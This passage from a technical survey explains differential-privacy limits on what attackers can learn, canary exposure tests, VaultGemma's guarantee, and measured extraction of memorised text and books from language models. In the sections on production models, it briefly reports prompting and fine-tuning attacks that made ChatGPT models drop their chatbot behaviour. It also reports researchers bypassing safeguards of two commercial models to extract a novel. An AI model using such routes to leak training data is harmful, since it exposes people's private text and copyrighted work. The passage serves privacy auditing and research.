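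Reconstructed images need a control, because a diffusion model can produce a convincing face from very little information. The age and hair colour might come from the release, while the eyes come from general patterns the diffusion model learned in training. One way to separate the two is to run the same attack on a release that uses somebody else's photograph and compare the results, as in Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' reconstruction advantage.

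Bourne and Allison's bound covers attacks that use a diffusion model trained on images from the same population, because it assumes the attacker knows the whole population distribution. It doesn't cover side information about the target, such as another photograph of the same person. They tested only the attack that averages other images, so one that uses a diffusion model might come closer to the bound.

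### Large budgets or no budget

Other researchers have defended large budgets on different grounds. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite Edwige Cyffers, who argued in 2025 that it is a mistake to reject large budgets in favour of defences with no guarantee. They also cite Michael Aerni and colleagues, who found in 2024 that budgets well above 1,000 can protect better against membership inference than some of those defences. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) cites earlier work in which even membership inference became much harder when the attacker had only realistic knowledge.

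These arguments support adding noise when the alternative is to add none. In Ziller and colleagues' experiments, noise at ε = 10⁹ or more reduced performance by at most about one point and stopped an attack that otherwise always succeeded. The arguments don't justify choosing ε = 10⁹ when a model would also work at ε = 16, the largest budget that gave a substantial guarantee in Bourne and Allison's CelebA results. They also don't justify telling patients that nobody can reconstruct their scans. Even if the noise stopped this attacker every time, that result would not apply to an attacker with a diffusion model, and a reconstruction that missed the 80% threshold could still show a tumour.

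## Controlled attacks on secrets in privately trained language models

An attack on text is easier to score than an attack on a photograph, because the attacker either names a password from the training data or doesn't. A researcher who planted the password also knows how likely a blind guess was to be right. That probability is harder to work out for real secrets, because some passwords and names are far more common than others.

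Swanberg and colleagues prove a bound for attacks on many such secrets at once, then compare it with attacks on small privately trained models.

### Counting hits on many people

In their attack game, each of n people has a secret, and the secrets are independent. The attacker knows the prior for each secret, the mechanism and all the other data. After seeing the release, the attacker submits a list of guesses and scores one point for each person whose secret they hit. The analyst decides what counts as a hit.

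The theorem for pure DP holds for every possible release. Let pᵢ be the prior probability that the attacker's actual guesses would hit person i. Imagine a separate coin for each person, which lands heads with the highest posterior probability that the single-record bound allows:

βᵢ = e^ε·pᵢ / (1 + (e^ε − 1)·pᵢ)

The probability of at least v hits is no greater than the probability of at least v heads.

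The proof considers the people in order. Even if the attacker knew the secrets of everyone already considered, the probability of hitting the next person would be at most βᵢ by Bayes' rule, because that person's secret is independent of the earlier ones. Each new hit is therefore no more likely than heads on the next coin flip, regardless of the earlier outcomes.

Suppose an attacker targets 100 bank customers with random four-digit PINs. At ε = 5, each coin lands heads 1.5% of the time, so the attacker can expect to recover at most 1.5 PINs, and the probability of recovering more than five is below 0.5%. The theorem also rules out a release that usually exposes nobody but exposes all 100 customers 1.5% of the time, which a limit on the expected number alone would allow.

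For approximate DP, the bound on the probability grows by at most nδ. With 100 targets and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is 0.001.

### A common password and a random one

Swanberg and colleagues apply the bound to three kinds of secret, including random nine-digit numbers and nine-digit passwords that people choose themselves. They assume the chosen passwords follow Zipf's law, under which a few are very popular and most are extremely rare. Their example of a popular password is 123456789, which people have used roughly 43 million times.

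The third is a name in an email from the energy company Enron. The prior depends on the surrounding text. The researchers sampled 500 passages, collected the names in them, and used GPT-2 to score how well each name fitted each passage. They then rescaled the scores into probabilities.

They report the limits as an advantage, (posterior − prior)/(1 − prior), which is 0 if the release doesn't help the attacker and 1 if it makes the attacker certain. Their figures imply a prior of about 18.5% for the most common password and 0.54% for the most likely name. The table applies the formula for β to these priors.

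| Secret | Before the release | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | Budget that keeps the advantage within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 45,000 | 17.8 |
| Most likely name | 0.54% | 1.5% | 45% | 99% | 2.37 |
| Most common password | 18.5% | 38% | 97% | 99.98% | 0.25 |

At ε = 1, the release can remove 1.4 bits of surprisal from the random number but only 1.0 bit from the common password. The random number is still much safer, because it has 28.5 bits left and the password has 1.4.

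The budget of 0.25 depends heavily on the assumed prior. If the most common password had a share of 2%, a budget of 1.3 would be enough. People with unusual passwords are much safer than the last row suggests. Under Zipf's law, more than half of the billion possible passwords are rarer than one in a billion, so at the same ε their owners are better protected than the owner of a random number.

### Attacks on scaled-down secrets

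*Beyond the Worst Case* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported the first experiments. The researchers used DP-SGD to train a simple model that predicts each character from the preceding ones. The only training text was one nine-digit number. Its first eight digits were fixed, and the attacker had to guess the ninth, which was drawn from a scaled-down version of one of the three priors. For each prior and privacy budget, the researchers trained and attacked 2,000 models.

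At ε = 1, the attack succeeded 38.0% of the time for passwords and 52.5% for names. The paper compares these rates with the 10% chance of correctly guessing one of ten equally likely digits, and concludes that real secrets are more vulnerable.

The scaled-down passwords are more vulnerable, but mostly because they are easier to guess in the first place. If they follow the same Zipf's law, with the paper's exponent of 1.1, always guessing the most common digit would succeed 37% of the time. With 2,000 models, the difference between that and the attack's 38% could easily be chance. For names, the researchers found that even at ε = 10 the attack barely beat a guess made without the model.

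In the revised paper, Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, training the finished model further on new data that contained 100 planted secrets. Each secret was a single token, the unit of text that a model processes, and had ten possible values. It was paired with another token that identified the person. The researchers created new tokens for both because earlier work had found that attacks on privately fine-tuned models hardly succeed without them. They tuned the training settings separately for each privacy budget, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

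The attacker saw only the final model. For each person, the attacker combined the model's probabilities for the ten values with the prior and chose the most likely value. For comparison, Swanberg and colleagues simulated an ideal attack, in which the attacker sees the secrets with Gaussian noise added and makes the best possible guess. A gap between the bound and the ideal attack suggests that the bound is loose, while a gap between the ideal attack and the one on GPT-2 suggests that the GPT-2 attack is weak.

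For uniformly random secrets, the bound and the ideal attack almost coincided. For passwords and names, the bound was looser, partly because this version assumes that the attacker always makes the guess with the highest prior probability. The attack on GPT-2 came close to the ideal attack at ε = 1 and ε = 100 but fell well short of it at ε = 10, especially for passwords and names. One likely reason is that this attacker sees only the final weights and misses anything the model learned early and later lost.

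Like the attacks that picked one image from a list of ten, these attacks test the formula well but are poor evidence about whole passwords or full names. For a random nine-digit number at ε = 10, the theorem is much more informative than the experiment.

### Canaries and exposure

Most tests of language models use canaries, which are random secrets that researchers insert into the training data and look for afterwards. Because the researchers choose a canary at random, they know its prior probability exactly, and the rest of the data contains no information about the canary.

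Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure. The analyst lists every candidate that could have been the canary, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

In one test without differential privacy, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. After training, the model gave this number the highest probability of the billion candidates. Its rank was therefore 1, and its exposure was log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9 bits, the maximum.

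Exposure resembles a fall in surprisal. Before training, all the candidates are equally likely, so the canary's surprisal is also 29.9 bits. If the attacker could narrow the list to r equally likely candidates, the surprisal would fall to log₂ r bits. This fall of 29.9 − log₂ r bits equals the exposure of a canary ranked r-th.

But exposure is based on rank rather than posterior probability, so a single canary's exposure can be far higher than 1.44ε without contradicting the guarantee. The mechanism in the PIN example prints the true PIN slightly more often than any other. At ε = 1, it prints the true PIN about once in 3,700 releases. When it does, the true PIN ranks first and its exposure is 13.3 bits, but the attacker's surprisal has fallen by only 1.4 bits and the printed PIN still has only a 0.027% chance of being right.

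A high rank also doesn't mean the model will produce the secret. In the example above, the model's most likely first digit was 0, so prompting it to complete the sentence would have missed the canary. Carlini and colleagues needed a search algorithm to find it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports exposure and exact recovery separately for a similar reason.

### From exposure to a privacy budget

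*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) shows that when a model has learned nothing, canaries rank at random. Their median exposure is then 1 bit, their mean exposure is about 1.44 bits, and a quarter of them exceed 2 bits.

With many canaries, the median also gives a lower limit on ε. Suppose half the canaries rank within the top fraction q of the candidates. A membership test that accepts everything in that fraction recognises half the canaries and wrongly accepts a fraction q of the others. Pure DP limits the ratio of these rates to e^ε, so ε must be at least ln(1/(2q)), or

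ε ≥ ln 2 · (median exposure − 1)

A median of 10 bits, for example, implies an ε of at least 6.2, before any allowance for sampling error. One canary that scores high by chance hardly affects the median.

Carlini and colleagues also tested DP-SGD on the same news data with one nine-digit canary. The table gives their results for δ = 10⁻⁹. A lower test loss means a better model.

| ε | Test loss | Exposure (bits) |
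|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |

(The last exposure exceeds the maximum of 29.9 because the researchers estimated it from a fitted curve.)

The private models' exposures are all within the range of chance. A model that has learned nothing about the canary shows an exposure of 3.2 bits or more 11% of the time. In the first three rows, this agrees with the theory, which ruled out recovery of a random nine-digit number. From ε = 89 upwards, the proof gives no limit, but the noise still made a large difference in practice, as it did with the medical images. However, one test on one canary is weak evidence of safety.

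### Bits leaked from long secrets

An earlier attempt to link budgets to secrets came from Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*. They describe a secret by its number of unknown bits, b, and limit how many of these a model can leak. If the Rényi divergence of order α is at most ε_α, the leak is at most

min over α of [ε_α·(α − 1)/(α·ln 2) + b/α] bits

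This is the Rényi bound on success probability, rewritten in bits. Under it, longer secrets can leak more bits but a smaller share of their total. For a mechanism that satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1, a random four-digit PIN can leak up to 7.3 of its 13.3 bits (55%), which gives the attacker at best about a 1 in 60 chance of guessing it. A random 16-digit card number can leak up to 16 of its 53 bits (30%), which gives at best about a 1 in 150 billion chance.

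Stock and colleagues first checked the bound on a simple model trained on a single ten-digit canary. They trained 10,000 copies at various noise levels and found that the measured leakage almost matched the bound.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text containing the words "John Doe's credit card number is" and 16 random digits. At first the privately trained models leaked almost nothing, so the researchers made the canary appear up to 280 times as often as ordinary text. Without privacy, the model then gave the right number a probability of 67%. With DP-SGD, even the lowest noise level prevented full recovery. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose moderately, from 38 to 45.

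The measured leak from GPT-2 was smaller than the bound allowed. But this attack used only the probability the model gave to the number after the prompt, so a better attack might have found a larger leak.

### VaultGemma

All these tests use models that are either very small or protect only their fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. It was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the earlier Gemma 2. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model trained with DP-SGD from the start. In November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared four models, with VaultGemma as the privately pretrained one.

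The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's team formed these sequences by joining short documents and splitting long ones. The guarantee therefore applies to a stretch of text about as long as two printed pages, not to a person or a document.

The training data contain nearly 13 billion such sequences, so δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. A mechanism that prints one random record in full would therefore satisfy the published ε and δ. DP-SGD doesn't do this, but that follows from how it adds Gaussian noise, not from ε and δ.

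Google's team tested the finished model on about a million training samples. They gave it 50 tokens of each and checked whether its continuation matched the next 50, either exactly or with edits of up to 10%. They found no matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some memorisation.

A result of zero in a million is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in a million, or about 38,000 sequences in the whole dataset. The result is expected for sequences that appear only once. At ε = 2, training on a sequence can make the model at most about 7.4 times as likely to reproduce it, ignoring δ, and a model not trained on it would almost never produce it by chance. The test is more informative about text that recurs in many sequences, which the guarantee protects much less.

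VaultGemma may also memorise less than other Gemma models partly because it is a weaker model. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size answered 40%. The team puts its overall performance roughly level with non-private models from five years earlier.

### A secret in several sequences

The unit of protection matters because the same secret can appear in several training sequences. A phone number, for example, may appear at the bottom of every email its owner sends. If it occurs in k sequences, the limit on the attacker's success rises from about e^ε times the baseline to about e^(kε) times, as it does for the records of k clones.

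VaultGemma's stated ε accounts for training on each sequence about four times on average, but not for copies of a document that ended up in different sequences. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times to give good sources more weight, and *VaultGemma* states that such copies count as separate units.

The table shows what VaultGemma's guarantee implies for an attacker who knows the text around a random secret and has one guess at it. The limits include δ, which grows faster than e^(kε).

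| Sequences with the secret | Four-digit PIN | Nine-digit number | 16-digit card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 9 billion |
| 4 | 30% | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 7 | No limit | 0.12% | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 | No limit | 49% | 0.8% |
| 13 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At 13 copies, the allowance for δ exceeds 1, so the published guarantee gives no protection to any secret, however long. A direct analysis of the noise could give better limits, because the standard rule for combining copies must hold for every mechanism with the same ε and δ.

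Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, turn the rule into a requirement on the secret. Suppose an attacker may submit m guesses, and the data holder wants to keep the chance of success below τ, where τ is at most one half. Under pure DP, it is enough for the most likely candidate to have a surprisal of at least

1.44·k·ε + log₂(m/τ) bits

At ε = 2, with 100 guesses and a limit of 1%, a secret that appears once needs 16.2 bits of surprisal. Each further copy raises the requirement by 2.9 bits. The surprisal must account for everything the attacker can learn from the rest of the training text, so a paraphrase elsewhere in the data lowers the surprisal.

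Che and colleagues also show that multiplying ε by the number of copies, k, can overstate the effect of copies on membership. Under this usual rule, at ε = 1, two copies of a record could raise a model's score for it by up to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the true maximum is 0.63.

Repetition affects canary tests too, since researchers often insert several copies to make memorisation easier to detect. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses 1, 3, 10 or 30 copies in its tests of fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, and also counts reconstructions with up to five edits. Jagielski points out that the ε inferred from repeated canaries must be divided by the number of copies, so a median exposure of 10 bits for canaries inserted ten times implies only that ε is at least 0.62 for a single copy.

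### Private pretraining and private fine-tuning

A privacy guarantee covers only the stage of training in which the noise was added. *VaultGemma* notes that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model memorised from its original training data. Likewise, if a hospital fine-tuned the VaultGemma model on patient letters without adding noise, the model's original guarantee would not cover those letters.

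Private fine-tuning can still help protect the data it covers. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared several defences on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and found that differential privacy consistently reduced the leakage of names the most, with little loss of performance. The names occurred naturally in the data, so the test is more realistic than one with canaries, but it is also harder to interpret because a model may produce some names from the surrounding text without having memorized them.

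## Observed extraction from released language models

Most released language models, unlike VaultGemma, carry no DP guarantee, so none of the proven limits apply to them. Researchers can only prompt a finished model and compare its output with text that was probably in its training data. The number of matches they find is a lower bound on how much can be extracted, because better prompts might recover more. They also need a baseline, since a model can complete a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable enough.

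### Matching output against the web

OpenAI and Google don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared output with nine terabytes of web text merged from four public training sets. It counted output as memorised if 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, appeared verbatim in that text.

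They first prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until each had produced a billion tokens. Between 0.09% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to a match. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, the same test gave only 0.02%. Two new attacks showed that the model had memorised more than this result suggested. One used unusual prompts and the other used fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and both made the model abandon its chatbot behaviour. After fine-tuning, the share of outputs containing a match rose from 0.29% to 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.97% to 20.5% for GPT-4.

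Even the stronger attack does not set an upper bound on how much training data can be extracted. It raised the extraction rate for the chat version of Llama 2 70B from zero to 3.7%, but the version without chat training reached 9.6% with no attack, so the chat version has probably memorized more training data than the attack recovered.

A prompting attack recovered over 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200. Automated tools found phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of the outputs they checked. An attacker without a nine-terabyte corpus to check against would have trouble telling a real phone number from an invented one. Looking for repeated strings wouldn't help much, because over 93% of the memorised strings appeared only once.

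### The probability of a passage

The standard test on a known text gives the model 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The model picks its most likely token at each step, so the result is a plain yes or no. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a finer measure called probabilistic extraction, which Jamie Hayes and others had introduced. If the true continuation is y₁ … y₅₀, the model produces it with probability

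p = Pr[y₁ | prompt] · Pr[y₂ | prompt, y₁] · … · Pr[y₅₀ | prompt, y₁ … y₄₉]

If a model generates a passage with probability p on each try, an attacker who samples repeatedly needs 1/p tries on average, and the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. At that threshold, an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of success. A researcher who has the true text can compute p without sampling, because a single pass of the model over the text gives the probability of each token, and p is the product of those probabilities.

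A threshold of 0.1% may sound low, but it requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that Llama 1 13B produces the true continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* with probability 14.3%. The standard test, which picks the likeliest token at each step, misses this because it produces a slightly different wording, which has a probability of 14.8%. The two continuations and a third variant have a combined probability of at least 35.8%. Counting near copies also raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

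### The model's surprisal and the attacker's

The surprisal of the true text under the model, −log₂ p, measures how often the model would produce that text. For the *Gatsby* passage, it is 2.8 bits. Surprisal under the model can be larger or smaller than the attacker's posterior surprisal, which measures how unlikely the attacker should think the true text is after studying the model.

An attacker who relies on the model's most likely continuation of the *Gatsby* passage gets the wording slightly wrong. If the probability p of generating the true text is 0.1%, that text appears in about one out of 1,000 responses, and nothing in the responses identifies it as the original.

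The attacker can also know more than can be inferred from p. Suppose that, after a person's name, a model gives a probability of 3% to a phone number used in many films and 1% to the person's real number. A second model, which was not trained on the person's data, also gives the film number a relatively high probability but gives the real one almost none. By comparing the two models, an attacker could become nearly certain of the real number, even though its surprisal under the first model is 6.6 bits.

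Calculating the attacker's posterior properly requires a prior for every candidate text and the probability that training on each candidate would have produced exactly this model. Nobody can compute the second quantity for a large language model, so studies report p instead.

The prompt is side information, and in the standard test it contains 50 tokens of the real text. If the record is the whole 100-token passage, the prompt reveals half of it and makes the rest easier to guess. Usually less than half of the surprisal then remains, so a correct completion would not count under Kaplan and colleagues' condition at ξ = 0.5. If the record is a card number that follows a known sentence, the prompt may remove hardly any surprisal, and a correct completion would then count.

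Longer prompts recover more. Cooper and colleagues could extract 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The extra text probably helps the attacker mainly by retrieving what the model has stored, rather than by making the book easier to guess from context, because comparable prompts extracted only the copyright notice from a novel published after the model's training.

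### Whole books

The same study covered 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several of the models were trained on. The researchers moved the test through each book in steps of ten characters and calculated the book's coverage, the share of its text that lies in at least one extracted continuation. The table shows coverage of two books at three thresholds for p.

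| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model contains almost all of one novel. As with photographs, a low average extraction rate does not rule out extensive extraction of individual works.

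For *Harry Potter*, the attacker needs only the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D" as a prompt, rather than half the book. Starting from those tokens, about 100 lines of code used Llama 3.1 70B to generate the rest of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The prompt removes almost none of the book's surprisal, so this extraction would count at almost any ξ.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the same novel from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of it nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The experiments covered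 eleven copyrighted books, and most recovered 10% or less of the text.

A bestseller is a poor stand-in for a person's record because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. These studies show how much text a model can memorize, but a letter that appears once in the training data may be much harder to extract.

### Text that anyone could have completed

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that models can complete passages that researchers have removed from the training data. Some examples are easy to explain. One prompt lists a few December dates with their weekdays, and the model continues the calendar. Another begins a list of American presidents with their terms of office.

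*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorised text into three groups. Models recite passages that occur many times in the training data, reconstruct predictable ones such as boilerplate, and recollect the rest. Producing a reconstructed passage reveals little because the passage had little surprisal to begin with. A recited passage, such as a phone number repeated in many emails, may have had high surprisal, but a guarantee for a single record would protect it only weakly. Such a guarantee would best protect recollected passages.

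Researchers can measure how much predictability contributes by running the same test on text the model cannot have seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. Given 50-token prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so predictability could account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

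Subtracting the rate for new passages, as in Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' reconstruction advantage, leaves 5.7 points for ten tokens and 0.7 for fifty. This difference is an average, so it doesn't show which completions came from memory.

When a prompt contains information about the target text, an extraction experiment needs a control that uses the same kind of prompt. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduce large parts of copyrighted books when prompted with plot summaries. Its score, based on short matching runs of words, averaged 35 and 49 in two settings, compared with 11 when the output for one book was scored against an unrelated book. But a summary contains names and phrases from its own book, so a model could produce some short matches from the prompt alone. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*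 (2026) raises this objection and calls for a control that runs the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books the model was never trained on.

### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues also used unseen text to decide how large p must be before it indicates memorisation. They paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, and removed quotations of older works from the newer ones. The probability of the most predictable 50-token continuation left in each newer book ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ across the four pairs. A continuation in the older book counts as memorised if its probability is higher than the maximum for the newer book in its pair. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

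Most of this text could not be extracted by sampling in practice. If a passage has probability p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of generating it requires about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. With a budget of 100,000 tries per passage, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3%, or 18.7% if near copies count. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is above the control level and can be extracted within a realistic budget.

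A probability of 10⁻²¹ is a surprisal of about 70 bits. The model gives the true passage a far higher probability than it usually gives comparable new text. This could help someone who already has the passage recognise it, but someone who doesn't would still have to guess 70 bits. The parity release also had informational memorisation that nobody could extract.

The controls are reliable only if the newer books are similar enough to the older ones. One newer book per author is too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and an author may write less predictably than before. The 0.1% threshold in the earlier book study leaves far more room for such differences.

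### Bits saved against a reference model

Instead of comparing two texts under one model, researchers can compare two models on one text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use a reference model to represent general knowledge, and measure how many bits the trained model saves beyond it:

bits memorised = log₂(max{p_model, p_ref} / p_ref)

Here p_model and p_ref are the probabilities the two models give the whole text. A model can compress a text to about −log₂ p bits, so the formula gives the reduction in compressed length. If a passage compresses to 120 bits with the reference model and 40 bits with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 80 bits. The result is zero if the trained model does no better than the reference, as should happen with a calendar or a list of presidents.

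This formula measures the drop in surprisal for a single text, so it is closer to Kaplan and colleagues' approach than an average would be. But both surprisals are computed from models, and an attacker may be able to predict the text better or worse than the reference model does. The reference model may also have memorised the text. For experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues chose reference models whose training data included the smaller model's data, so the formula can miss text that both models have memorised.

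To measure how much a model can store, they also trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contained exactly 704 bits, and general knowledge could not help predict it. The total memorised rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,000 such sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

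This figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both figures are the most that training achieved in those experiments, so the true capacity could be higher.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter held for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model's capacity would be 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, this capacity would provide about a tenth of a bit per 50-token passage, far too little to reveal anything. But the capacity need not be spread evenly, and a novel of 440,000 characters, compressed to 2 bits per character, would take up only 110,000 bytes, or about one part in 33,000 of the total.

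Morris and colleagues then trained models on carefully deduplicated real text. As the training set grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it almost equalled the rate for unseen passages. They conclude that all the remaining extraction came from generalisation, and that producing a text does not by itself prove memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that the unseen text may have contained near copies of training passages, and that a negative result for one procedure doesn't discredit a calibrated result from another. The two sets of findings are compatible. Removing duplicates eliminates recitation, and recitation probably explains much of Llama's memorisation of *Harry Potter*. The average extraction rate for ordinary web passages can also be near zero while a few texts remain fully extractable.

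### The shortest program

Cohen and colleagues propose a test that needs neither unseen text nor a prior. An attack is convincing if a short program can produce the text with the model's help but no comparably short program can produce it without the model. They score an attack by

quality = 1 − |A| / K

where |A| is the length of the attacking program and K is the length of the shortest program that produces a matching text on its own. A score near 1 means that nearly all the information came from the model. The comparison with K is essential. A program that prints "34" a thousand times is much shorter than its output, but it needs no model, so |A| is no smaller than K and the score is zero or less.

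For example, if the 100 lines of code in the *Harry Potter* extraction average 40 characters, the program takes 4,000 bytes, including the six-token prompt. If the book has 440,000 characters and the best compressor reaches 2 bits per character, K is about 110,000 bytes and the quality is 1 − 4,000/110,000, or 96%. Correcting the small errors in the generated copy, roughly 600 words at four bytes each, would lower the quality to 94%. A language model that had never seen the book might compress it to 1 bit per character. Even without counting that model's length, the quality would still be 88%, corrections included.

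A short quotation gives a very different result. An earlier test by Avi Schwarzschild and others treats a text as memorised if a shorter prompt makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues searched for such a prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after Llama 2 13B was trained. They found a 22-token prompt that gave the remark's tokens an average probability above 0.9. Each token from the model's 32,000-token vocabulary takes 15 bits to specify, so the prompt alone takes 330 bits. The 105-character remark needs only about 210 bits at the same compression rate as the novel. Because the program is longer than the compressed remark, the test that compares these lengths correctly rejects the attack.

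The prompt is part of the program, so every bit of side information in it counts toward the program's length. An attack that needs 50 tokens of the real text to extract the next 50 can't score much above one half, however many passages it covers. For a single passage, the code alone would be longer than the text. The test therefore works better for whole books than for short strings such as phone numbers.

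Its main weakness is that nobody can compute K. A compressor gives only an upper limit on K, so the true score may be lower than the estimate. Cohen and colleagues suggest trying many compressors, but they also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some texts with very short programs would go undetected by any efficient check. A novel seems unlikely to be one of those texts.

### Removing a text and training again

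Even a convincing extraction doesn't show which record caused it. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model completed four short passages from the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. It had presumably learned them from other sources, so a different model trained on Coates's book might still complete them if the book were removed from its training data.

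Measuring a record's effect requires retraining the model without it, which *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) does for a group of passages. The researchers looked for training documents that a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could continue verbatim for 25 tokens, and found many software licences and other boilerplate. They then removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised sequences from the data and trained a second model. If the second model still completes a sequence, near copies or predictability must be enough without exact copies.

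Measuring the effect of one person's record would take many such runs, because training is random and can produce different models from the same data. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models, since they have neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training.
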